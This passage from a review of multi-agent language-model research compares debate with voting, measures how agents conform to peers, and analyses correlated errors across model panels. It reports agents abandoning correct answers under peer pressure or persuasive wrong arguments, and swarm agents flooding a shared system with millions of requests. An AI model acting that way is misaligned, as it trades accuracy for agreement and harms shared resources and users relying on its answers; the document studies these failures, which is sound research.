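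Hu, Tan and colleagues tested their theory mainly on tasks in which models judge other models' answers. They compared a debate among seven agents, lasting up to ten rounds, with a vote among seven initial answers. Debate won in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model in the test, did better with debate on all six tasks. Its score at judging which of two responses follows an instruction, for example, rose from 77.8% to 81.8%. Llama 3.1 8B lost almost eight points on a set of reasoning tasks. One possible explanation is that stronger models are better at recognising good arguments. But the experiment matched only the number of agents, and a debate that ran all ten rounds produced more than ten times as many answers as the vote. The results therefore don't show that debate is better when both methods use the same amount of computation.

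### Choosing which messages each agent reads

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared costs more carefully in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*. Their teams combined three models, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Mistral Small 3.2, which answered and then revised their answers twice. Between rounds, a small neural network chose which earlier responses each agent would read. They trained the network on questions with known answers, rewarding it when an agent moved from a wrong answer to a right one and penalising it for the reverse. This is one way to give right answers more influence than wrong ones.

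The cost measure counted the tokens agents read and wrote, and adjusted for cost differences between models. The vote could use more than nine answers, up to roughly the cost of a full debate. The table compares the best voting result with a debate in which agents read everything and one in which the network chose the messages.

| Task | Best vote | Full debate | Selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
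| Hard competition maths | 64.0 | 65.7 | 68.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 63.3 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| Difficult exam questions | 66.2 | 63.7 | 66.3 |

The evidence is too thin to support Ye and colleagues' claim that their result on multi-agent debate (MAD) "ends the debate on whether MAD is valuable". Each test had only 100 questions, and the lead on exam questions is less than one question. On that task the network also forwarded an average of 17.5 of the 18 possible messages, so its gain of almost three points over full debate is more likely due to chance than to selection.

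The science result is stronger. Full debate beat the best vote by four points without any trained network, and adding votes had stopped helping. A vote across the three models scored 62.7% with five answers and 59.8% with twelve. When more votes don't help, even a discussion that takes a lot of compute can be a better use of that compute. Ferreira's mixed teams gave the opposite result, but they used mostly smaller models on easier questions, where the vote was already right about nine times out of ten. The advantage of debate may therefore depend on both the models and the difficulty of the task.

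### A leader that asks for help when unsure

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, changed which agents read each other's messages and when discussion takes place. One agent, the leader, first answers alone. The system outputs that answer if the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens show enough confidence. Otherwise, another agent criticises the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a further agent offers support, and the system may then consult an expert agent. Only the leader reads the others' messages, so a weak agent can't mislead the whole group.

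This arrangement breaks the condition behind the martingale result, but that alone doesn't make discussion helpful. Yoa's group also prove that their system improves on the leader alone, and here the assumptions do much of the work. They assume that an unsure leader will sometimes receive a correct seed, that a seed raises its accuracy, and that the exchange does no harm without one. If the leader is unsure on 20% of questions, receives a seed in half of those cases and becomes 20 percentage points more accurate when it does, the overall gain is at least two points:

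0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02

On 500 maths problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the leader system scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and an ordinary debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. A vote among five copies of the leader system scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, a lead of 1.6 points, or eight problems, over the seven-answer vote at a similar token count. The paper's formal definition of cost includes only the tokens that agents generate, so the two methods may differ in how much text they read. With GPT-4.1 mini, the leader system beat the vote by only two problems out of 500.

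Most of the saving comes from skipping discussion when the leader is confident. Confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to accuracy. Across the two models, answers with token probabilities of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for those below 0.5. Discussion can't correct the mistakes among the most confident answers because the system skips it for them, just as a system that debates only after a split vote misses unanimous errors.

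Yoa's group compared their system with a vote that always uses seven answers. Some voting methods stop early when the first few answers agree, and Ferreira and colleagues note that these need fewer answers without losing accuracy. A comparison with such a vote would be fairer, because both methods would then do more work on harder questions. The leader's improvement may also come partly from having a second try, and a comparison with reflection would show whether it does.

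## What a peer's answer does to an agent

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with reflection in five agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to separate the effect of peers from the effect of a second try.

Five agents separately answered each of 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and disagreed on 1,048. Eight of these had no later data, which left 1,040 questions and 5,200 first answers. For each first answer, the researchers called the model three more times, each time starting from that answer. In one call the agent saw only its first answer and a request to reconsider. In another it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the last it saw their reasoning as well. No prompt mentioned a majority or asked for agreement.

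### Changes with and without a peer

Hao's group sorted the pairs by what the agent did across the three calls:

| What the agent did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Changed its answer when it reconsidered alone | 1,923 |
| Kept its answer alone, but switched to a peer's after seeing the answers | 960 |
| Kept its answer in both of those calls, but switched to a peer's after seeing the reasoning | 487 |
| Kept its answer in all three calls | 1,687 |
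| Other patterns, such as switching to an answer no peer had given | 143 |

In 37% of pairs, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. An agent conforms if it keeps its answer when it reconsiders alone but switches to a peer's answer when it sees one. Of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer alone, it conformed in 960 (29.3%).

Agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing their peers' answers, but in 1,342 of those cases the same agent also changed its answer when alone. Without the agent-alone control, an experimenter would have counted far more conformity.

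The 37% comes from disputed questions, where the model is least certain, and it depends on how the prompt is worded. On a set of graduate-level science questions, asking the agent to "reconsider" changed 16.7% of answers, while asking it to answer again changed 8.8%. Some of the 960 switches may also be due to chance, because an agent might have changed its answer between calls even with no peer present.

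Other models behaved differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its disputed answers when it reconsidered alone. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% alone but 48% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own. By the same definition, about 22% of the stable DeepSeek pairs and 39% of the stable Qwen pairs counted as conforming.

Conformity is much rarer on questions the model finds easy. Hao's group took 14,055 cases that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had answered correctly, most of them on questions that the GPT-4o agents had never disputed. They showed each model the answers of four peers, three of whom gave the same wrong answer. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%.

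### Corrections and new errors

Conformity sometimes helps. Of the 960 switches, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, 349 replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Agents that changed their answers on their own did better, with 727 corrections and 452 new errors. Among the 487 agents that switched only after reading their peers' reasoning, new errors outnumbered corrections 166 to 146.

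These counts understate how well agents respond to right answers, because an agent can be corrected only by a peer that is right. In 891 of the 1,811 pairs where the agent gave a stable wrong answer alone, no peer was correct. Hao and colleagues therefore counted only the wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. After this adjustment, wrong agents switched to the right answer 33.1% of the time, and right agents switched to a wrong answer 24.4% of the time. Right answers were therefore more influential than wrong ones, which is necessary for discussion to help.

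Reading the peers' reasoning didn't widen this advantage. It raised corrections to 40.4% and new errors to 32.1%, so the gap stayed at just over eight points. The unadjusted figures show how much depended on the number of peers on each side:

| Peers who shared the agent's first answer | Right agents that switched to a wrong answer: answers only | With reasoning | Wrong agents that switched to the right answer: answers only | With reasoning |
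|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| One | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| Two | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Three | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

An agent that was right when all four peers were wrong nearly always gave up its answer after reading their arguments. In the bottom row, the agent and three peers all gave the same wrong answer, and only the fourth peer was right. Agents switched to the right answer 18.9% of the time when they saw only answers and 14.8% when they saw everyone's reasoning. The difference is 11 agents out of 270 and may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a correct argument can overcome several wrong ones.

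In real debates, questions that most peers get wrong are also likely to be harder. To separate the effect of peers' answers from that of difficulty, the researchers took 250 questions that a GPT-4o agent had answered wrongly and showed it peer answers they had made up, with no reasoning attached. The agent ended up right 5.6% of the time when none of its four peers was correct, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If it had only counted answers, it would have been right about half the time when its peers were evenly split, so it could recognise the right answer to some extent. But a single correct peer rarely changed the outcome when the other three agreed on a wrong answer.

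### Arguments for wrong answers

Du's group hadn't tested how well detailed arguments for wrong answers persuade agents. Hao and colleagues did so in 500 cases, chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to give in. The prompt told the model that its previous answer was the correct one, and then showed it a single peer with a wrong answer. The peer gave only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added general remarks that didn't address the question, or gave a plausible but mistaken argument. The general remarks stated, for example, that the option fitted the overall context of the question. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer:

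| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and general remarks | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and mistaken argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Empty remarks made GPT-4o more likely to choose the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. A specific mistaken argument was the most persuasive message for all three models. The overall level of the GPT-4o figures means little, because GPT-4o had started with the same wrong answer in 193 of the 500 cases. The differences between messages are more informative, although the longer messages may have been more persuasive partly because of their length. The experiment had no matching arguments for right answers, so it can't show whether good arguments persuade more than bad ones.

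### Better answers but the same vote

Reading peers' messages made individual agents more accurate, but it didn't improve the group's answer:

| What agents saw before the vote | Agents right, disputed questions | Vote right, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answers) | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Their own first answer | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers too | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
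| Peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

A majority vote depends only on which answer has the most support. If three of five agents are right and discussion persuades the other two, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the vote stays right. If one of the three right agents gives in to two who agree on a wrong answer, individual accuracy falls by 20 points, but the vote becomes wrong. Compared with having agents reconsider alone, letting them read their peers' reasoning corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

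The paper's totals imply that the vote was right on about 47% of the disputed questions, whether agents had reconsidered alone or read their peers' reasoning. Individual accuracy rose from 42.2% to 45.9%, probably in large part because agents joined majorities that were already right. The agents therefore did better than the martingale model predicts, since average accuracy stays flat in that model, but the user of a system that votes would have gained nothing.

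Debate in which agents read each other's reasoning used 57% more tokens than having agents reconsider alone. Both totals include the 3,500 tokens spent on first answers, so the percentage understates the difference in the second round, where debate used 3.6 times as many tokens. These results come from identical agents and a single exchange.

### Ten small agents and two controls

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested longer debates among weaker models. Ten agents on the same small model answered, then revised their answers twice after reading all nine peers. In one control, agents received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, which showed whether extra text affects an agent even when it has no bearing on the question. The maths problems were school problems with unusually large numbers,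 and the exam questions covered difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. These are the percentages of correct team answers:

| Task and model | One agent | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Maths, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
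| Exams, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Exams, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Exams, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's maths score compared with a single agent, but agents that revised alone or read about unrelated problems scored slightly higher. Debate never beat revising alone in the main tests, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama are small enough to be chance.

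Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three ways in which debate fails, the first of which is sycophantic conformity, where agents adopt the most common answer among their peers. They report a rate of up to 85.5%, for Qwen on the exam questions, but this can't be the share of agents that switched, because on average 87.2% of a team's agents already gave the same answer before any discussion. The measure is also about 25% when the peers are answering unrelated four-option questions, which is the rate at which answers would match by chance, so it appears to include agents that held the common answer from the start. Comparing debate with revising alone gives better evidence of conformity. Agreement among the Qwen agents was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after revising alone, while the team's accuracy was six points lower after debate.

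Contextual fragility means that reading other agents' text disrupts correct reasoning. Ministral agents with the right answer to a maths problem lost it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' responses, while agents with a wrong answer found the right one only 10.7% of the time. Pressure to agree can't be the main cause, because agreement was lower after debate (42.3%) than after agents revised alone (55.2%). Unrelated reasoning also did harm, so the extra text itself caused some of the damage.

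A limit on the length of replies can produce a similar collapse. In an earlier run of the exam questions with a 350-token limit, 82.2% of Ministral's final replies in debate ended before reaching an answer. Debate scored 26.3 points below revising alone in that run, but only 3.3 points below after the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens. They kept the 350-token limit for the maths problems, where fewer than 1% of replies were unusable.

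In consensus collapse, the vote discards a right answer that at least one agent gave. Ministral had the largest gap on maths, where the team scored 20.7% and a perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever any agent gives it, would have scored 53.0%. But a large gap doesn't show that discussion caused the failure. On the exam questions, the gap for Qwen was 21.0 points when agents revised alone and 13.7 after debate. It was smaller after debate because at least one agent was right on only 74.3% of questions, compared with 87.7% after revising alone.

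Bertalanič and Fortuna also blame the vote for a result that has a simpler explanation. On the exam questions, Qwen agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and lost only 12.9% of their right ones, yet the team did worse than agents revising alone. But about 60% of the agents' answers were right, so the lower rate applied to more answers:

0.60 × 12.9 = 7.7 points lost

0.40 × 18.9 = 7.6 points gained

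The corrections and new errors cancelled out before the agents voted.

### Debates that lose accuracy

Some debates make a team less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten teams of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared each team's vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. After debating, all ten teams did worse on common-sense questions, seven on general exam questions, and four on school maths.

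Teams with weak members lost the most accuracy. Three Mistral agents dropped from 33.6% to 24.4% accuracy on the exam questions, and a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. Two GPT-4o mini agents with one Llama agent lost only 1.6 points, within the margin of error. The team that combined all three models gained 5.6 points on the same questions, so mixing models didn't always reduce accuracy. Wynn and colleagues also found that many teams kept getting worse from round to round.

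They attribute many of the losses to agents agreeing with a peer's mistake instead of challenging it. Comparing votes before and after a debate can't establish this by itself, because the controls in the two other experiments show that reconsidering an answer or working with a long context can also change it.

### Agreement and correctness measured apart

If pressure to agree affects debates, an experimenter should be able to increase it and measure the effect on accuracy. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, did this by adding statements about the agents' relationships to their instructions, without changing the debate procedure. The statements gave each pair of agents a positive or negative score for how much they liked each other, how much they trusted each other, or how they responded to each other's proposals.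 For responses to proposals, a positive score meant that the agents should follow each other's lead, and a negative score meant that they should go against it.

A team of three different openly available models answered 1,000 exam questions and revised their answers twice. On questions where they initially disagreed, the models reached a unanimous answer 33.8% of the time when told to oppose each other and 76.9% of the time when told to follow each other. The share of unanimous answers that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%, so a user would have had less reason to trust them. Correct unanimous answers about doubled, from 23% to 45% of the disputed questions, but wrong ones nearly tripled, from 11% to 32%.

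When two of the three agents began with the correct answer, the debate ended in a wrong consensus in 2.8% of cases if agents opposed each other and 1.9% if they followed each other. Most of the extra wrong agreement among agents that followed each other must therefore have come from debates that began with a wrong majority or three different answers.

Agents were usually most accurate when their instructions didn't mention relationships. Against that baseline, telling agents that all their relationships were positive lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered two teams, two sets of questions and three kinds of relationship. Telling them that all their relationships were neutral lowered it in all 12.

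In other tasks, agreement is valuable in itself. Shen and colleagues also had agents share a simulated fishery, in which the remaining fish double each month up to a fixed limit, so the group must leave at least half of the stock in the water. Positive relationships led to more sustainable fishing than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. The agents' readiness to go along with others, which had produced wrong exam answers, helped them limit their catch.

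### Instructions to resist

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to give in. Hao's group wrote a prompt that told an agent to check the question independently and to change its answer only if it could state a concrete reason. Among agents that answered correctly and consistently on their own, they first tested the prompt on the 294 most at risk of switching to a wrong answer. Harmful switches fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. But selecting these agents required the correct answers, which aren't available when agents are debating to find them.

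A usable version has to identify agents at risk without knowing the correct answers. The researchers trained a statistical model on features such as an agent's confidence and the number of peers who disagreed with it. Given one agent that later switched to a peer's answer and one that did not, the model ranked the first as more at risk 80% of the time. For harmful switches alone, it did so only 66% of the time.

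When the researchers gave the warning to the 20% of agents most likely to switch, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1. Switches between wrong answers fell by 5.5 points, and accuracy didn't measurably change. The estimates are imprecise, but the warning seems to have blocked corrections along with errors. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) argues that remedies for conformity in general trade openness to peers for resistance to them.

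### Assigned dissent and anonymity

A designer can also assign an agent to disagree, as Liang's group did, but such an agent may argue against a correct answer. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses this as a problem of incentives. Agents with opposing positions produce misleading messages to win, while agents that seek consensus drop disagreements that contain useful information. Under one of the paper's prompts, each debater still defends an assigned answer but must accept valid points from the other side and name a possible flaw in its own argument.

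The negative relationships in the experiment by Shen's group had a similar effect to assigned dissent. On the exam questions, they cut the open models' rate of consensus by 41% to 54% and their accuracy by 7% to 14%, compared with stating no relationship. Making agents disagree with everyone prevented much of the wrong agreement, but it also stopped them from learning from peers who were right.

Anonymity removes a different source of pressure, the peer's name or reputation. It can't remove conformity altogether, because the peers in the debates by Hao's group already had anonymous labels such as "Agent 1", and 29.3% of stable agents still conformed. Hiding names may be more useful in a team where agents know that one member runs on a stronger model. But agents can still see how many peers are on each side, and that number had a large effect in Hao's experiments.

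### Choosing whom to believe

A remedy that blocks errors but lets corrections through needs some sign of which answers are right. Agents' stated confidence is a poor guide. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agents stated exactly 100% confidence in 78% to 96% of their first answers, depending on the model. After debating the maths problems, Ministral agents stated an average confidence of 98% and were right 14% of the time. In Hao's experiment, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5% for right answers and 97.2% for wrong ones.

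Showing each agent fewer peers doesn't solve the problem either. When Qwen agents read two randomly chosen peers instead of nine, their accuracy on the exam questions stayed at 60.7%, six points below their accuracy when revising alone. Limiting what agents read can help only if the system chooses the peers well.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a small neural network to make this choice. After each round, software measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. The network uses these similarities to decide which peers each agent will read, and a second network adjusts how random the agent's next reply will be. During training, both received a reward when the final answer was correct. The researchers trained them on easy school maths or science questions and tested them mostly on other sets. The table gives the average results for agents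 on Qwen3-8B, a small model:

| Method | Maths accuracy | Accuracy on other questions | Tokens per maths problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 65.2% | 68.2% | 4,500 |
| Vote among 16 answers | 66.6% | 66.9% | 23,700 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 65.5% | 33,500 |
| Debate filtered by confidence | 63.5% | 67.2% | 43,200 |
| Debate filtered by perplexity | 65.1% | 67.7% | 21,900 |
| Debate with chosen peers | 72.3% | 73.7% | 10,900 |

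Perplexity measures how unlikely text is according to a model, so a filter based on it favours fluent reasoning, which may still be wrong. Neither filter beat a plain vote. Debate with chosen peers beat every other method on average and used less than half as many tokens as the vote among 16 answers. Wu and colleagues also tested versions in which agents read all of their peers' answers or none, and both did worse. The version with no peers is much like a self-reflection control, so the gain from chosen peers doesn't seem to come only from a second try.

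Similarity between answers can't directly show which side of a dispute is right. The network may have learned when a group is likely to be wrong together, or when an agent should keep its own answer, but the results don't show which. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, choosing peers raised average maths accuracy from 49.3% in ordinary debate to 62.6%, but that comparison didn't include a vote without discussion. The method also needs training questions with known answers, which are hard to get for work without an answer key.

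## Panels of models that make the same mistakes

When several models answer a question separately and all agree, their agreement is only as good as evidence as the models are independent. They can't conform to each other without exchanging messages, but they may have learned the same mistakes if they learned from much the same text.

### How often two models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured models' shared mistakes in three collections of outputs. Two came from public leaderboards that rank models on multiple-choice exam questions. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's had 349 models answering 12,032. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers compared a sample of the ratings with their own.

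Two accurate models agree on most exam questions because both are right. Kim's group therefore took only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. On the Helm questions, the average pair matched 60% of the time, whereas models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

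More accurate models shared more of their errors. In a statistical model of the Helm data, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 74%. Having the same developer raised the rate by two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture added another eight. The effect of accuracy remained after controlling for these factors, so choosing strong models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

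Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because exam writers include wrong options that look plausible, and people would often choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the result. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and this happens more often to accurate models.

### Copies of one model

Agents running on the same model are the extreme case. In an early version of one of Anthropic's swarm experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch (a separate line of work on the program) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm had to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either a program that draws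 images by simulating light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

If the 30 agents had voted on a branch name, "mvp-game-loop" would have won a clear majority, but only because of one model's habit. Habits that agents have in common can also do damage when the agents share a resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They began sending requests 30 times per second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude.

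Different models can also agree when a question has no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D after each. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, some pairs of models reached 0.35. The cause may be trivial, such as a tendency to pick a letter that appears in the string, but it can't be shared knowledge of a correct answer.

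### The effective number of votes

The error correlation *r* measures whether two agents are wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if one agent's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 if the two always fail together. Kim's measure instead takes the questions that both models got wrong and counts matching answers.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts *r* into a number of independent votes. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If an agent is right with probability *p*, its score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent scores has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance when every pair of agents has an error correlation of *r*:

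*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent votes would have. That number is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten agents with *r* = 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 votes. A hundred count as 1.98 votes, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/*r*, which is 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. Having the models reason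 step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

Panels of ten people counted as four to six votes on the same kinds of item, but this comparison favours people because Kohli defined the right answer as the human majority's answer. Any mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

Even a panel with few effective votes can be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products in online shops, 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, counted as only 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed each individual judge. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

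*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) describes the other extreme. It covers daily stock recommendations that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made separately between February and November 2026. When all three rated the same stock in a calm market, they unanimously recommended buying it 97% of the time. The models were therefore nearly always right together or wrong together, with an error correlation of 0.96, and the three counted as 1.03 independent votes. An investor could learn little from their agreement because they almost always agreed.

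### Limits of the formula

The effective number describes how much an average of votes varies, not how often the majority is right. For example, suppose 101 agents are each right 60% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5. That correlation could arise in at least two ways. The agents might all give the same answer on a random half of the questions, perhaps because they learned it from the same source, and answer independently on the rest. Or the questions might differ in difficulty, so that each agent is right 88% of the time on three fifths of them and 18% on the others.

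| | Common answer on half the questions | Easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Majority vote right | 79% | 60% |
| All 101 agents wrong | 20% | Almost never |

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives the general form of the first case. In that case, the effective number can't exceed 2, but the vote still improves as the panel grows because the agents answer half of the questions independently. In the second case, voting never helps because the majority is reliably wrong on the hard questions.

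The bottom row sets the limit for a perfect selector. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), about twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. A perfect selector would therefore have scored 94.8%, while the best single model scored 83.6%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few of those may reflect faults in the answer key or the automatic grading. Debate can exceed this limit by producing a new answer, as in the arithmetic debate that ended in 400.

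The format of the question also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen found that when 79 graduate-level science questions came with multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to answer the same questions without options, they all failed on the same ten. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference.

The formula also treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose two of five agents are right and three are wrong. The three win the vote if they give the same wrong answer, but if each gives a different one, the right answer wins with two votes.

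### More votes on yes-or-no questions

On a yes-or-no question, wrong answers can't scatter, because there is only one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested polling on questions of this kind. They drew 25 answers from each of five openly available models and took the majority for each model, and also pooled all 125 answers. The questions covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and events that happened after the models' training data ended. These are the percentages of right answers for two of the four sets:

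| Model | Expert questions: one answer | Vote among 25 | Factual questions: one answer | Vote among 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.3 | 28.7 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 10.1 | 11.7 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 11.7 | 8.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 | 25.1 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 | 20.2 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

Repeated votes make a model's answer to each question more stable, whether that answer is right or wrong, so losses on hard questions can cancel out gains on easy ones.

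Pooling the five models also produced no consistent gain, nor did giving more weight to confident answers. On the forecasts, every method did about as well as guessing. The models were better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was right. Such predictions could still help a system find questions that models are likely to get wrong together.

The experiment was too small to rule out modest gains. Three of the sets had 100 questions each, so the margin of error was roughly nine points, and GPT-oss-20B did gain six points on the factual questions. The expert set had only 35 questions, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer, so any vote among similar models was likely to do badly on it.

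Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that polling works only where something outside the panel, such as a proof checker, can verify the answers. They consider yes-or-no questions the most favourable case for polling, but in one respect these questions are the least favourable, because every agent that is wrong votes for the same answer.

### A jury of different models

Liu (2026) found in *LLMs as a Jury* that choosing an answer by agreement can work well without any outside check. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Each model in a panel that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 then solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or the other models' work. The software selected a candidate whose answer matched the panel's most common one.

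Liu compared this "jury" with four trained verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions written by other models. The comparison also included a vote among the 12 candidates and scores that Qwen gave its own work. All methods chose from the same candidates, so differences in accuracy came only from the selection:

| Method of selection | Competition maths, 2024 (30 problems) | Broader maths set (500) | Graduate-level science (198) |
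|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's scores for its own solutions | 30.0% | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| Vote among Qwen's solutions | 36.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Best of the four trained verifiers | 56.7% | 95.6% | 32.3% |
| Jury | 56.7% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selector | 56.7% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

The jury equalled or beat every verifier on all three sets. It beat the best verifier by five maths problems out of 500 and seven science questions out of 198, but both leads could be due to chance. It clearly beat the other three verifiers on each of those two sets. The jury needed no training on labelled solutions, although it needed several models to solve each problem in full.

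The science scores are suspiciously low. When Liu's panel answered those questions directly, its majority answer was right on 36.9% of them, while the best model in Chen's experiment scored 84.6% on questions from the same set. A limit on reply length or a fault in extracting answers may have lowered Liu's scores, so the comparison between methods is more convincing on the maths problems.

A mixed panel might score higher than Qwen just because its members are stronger. To test this, Liu compared panels of different models with one model answering the same number of times, keeping the average accuracy of the members equal. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on the 2024 competition problems, which is only four or five more right answers out of 30. Chen ran a similar comparison on exam questions and found a smaller average gain of 2.7 points.

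Liu attributes the advantage to less correlated errors. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family, and 0.47 between families. By the formula, four answers from one model count as 1.3 independent votes, and four from different families count as 1.7. This difference is probably too small to explain the whole gain. Much of the rest probably arises because wrong answers are scattered.

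Liu's own theory includes this scattering. It multiplies the chance that all the models are wrong by the chance that they all make the most common mistake. Suppose four models are all wrong on 20% of questions, and each then makes the common mistake with a probability of 0.5. They agree on the wrong answer to about 1% of questions:

0.2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.0125

If the probability is 0.9, the rate rises to 13%:

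0.2 × 0.9⁴ = 0.131

The rate was zero on the competition problems, 0.4% on the broader maths set, 3.0% on the science questions and 14.3% on difficult exam questions. In some of the science cases, all the models applied the same textbook convention, such as giving a quantity in its usual unit when the question required another.

Like the panels in *Consensus is Not Verification*, the jury had no access to an outside check. The two results are consistent if the success of polling depends on whether models give different wrong answers. In maths there are many possible wrong answers, and separate models often give different ones.

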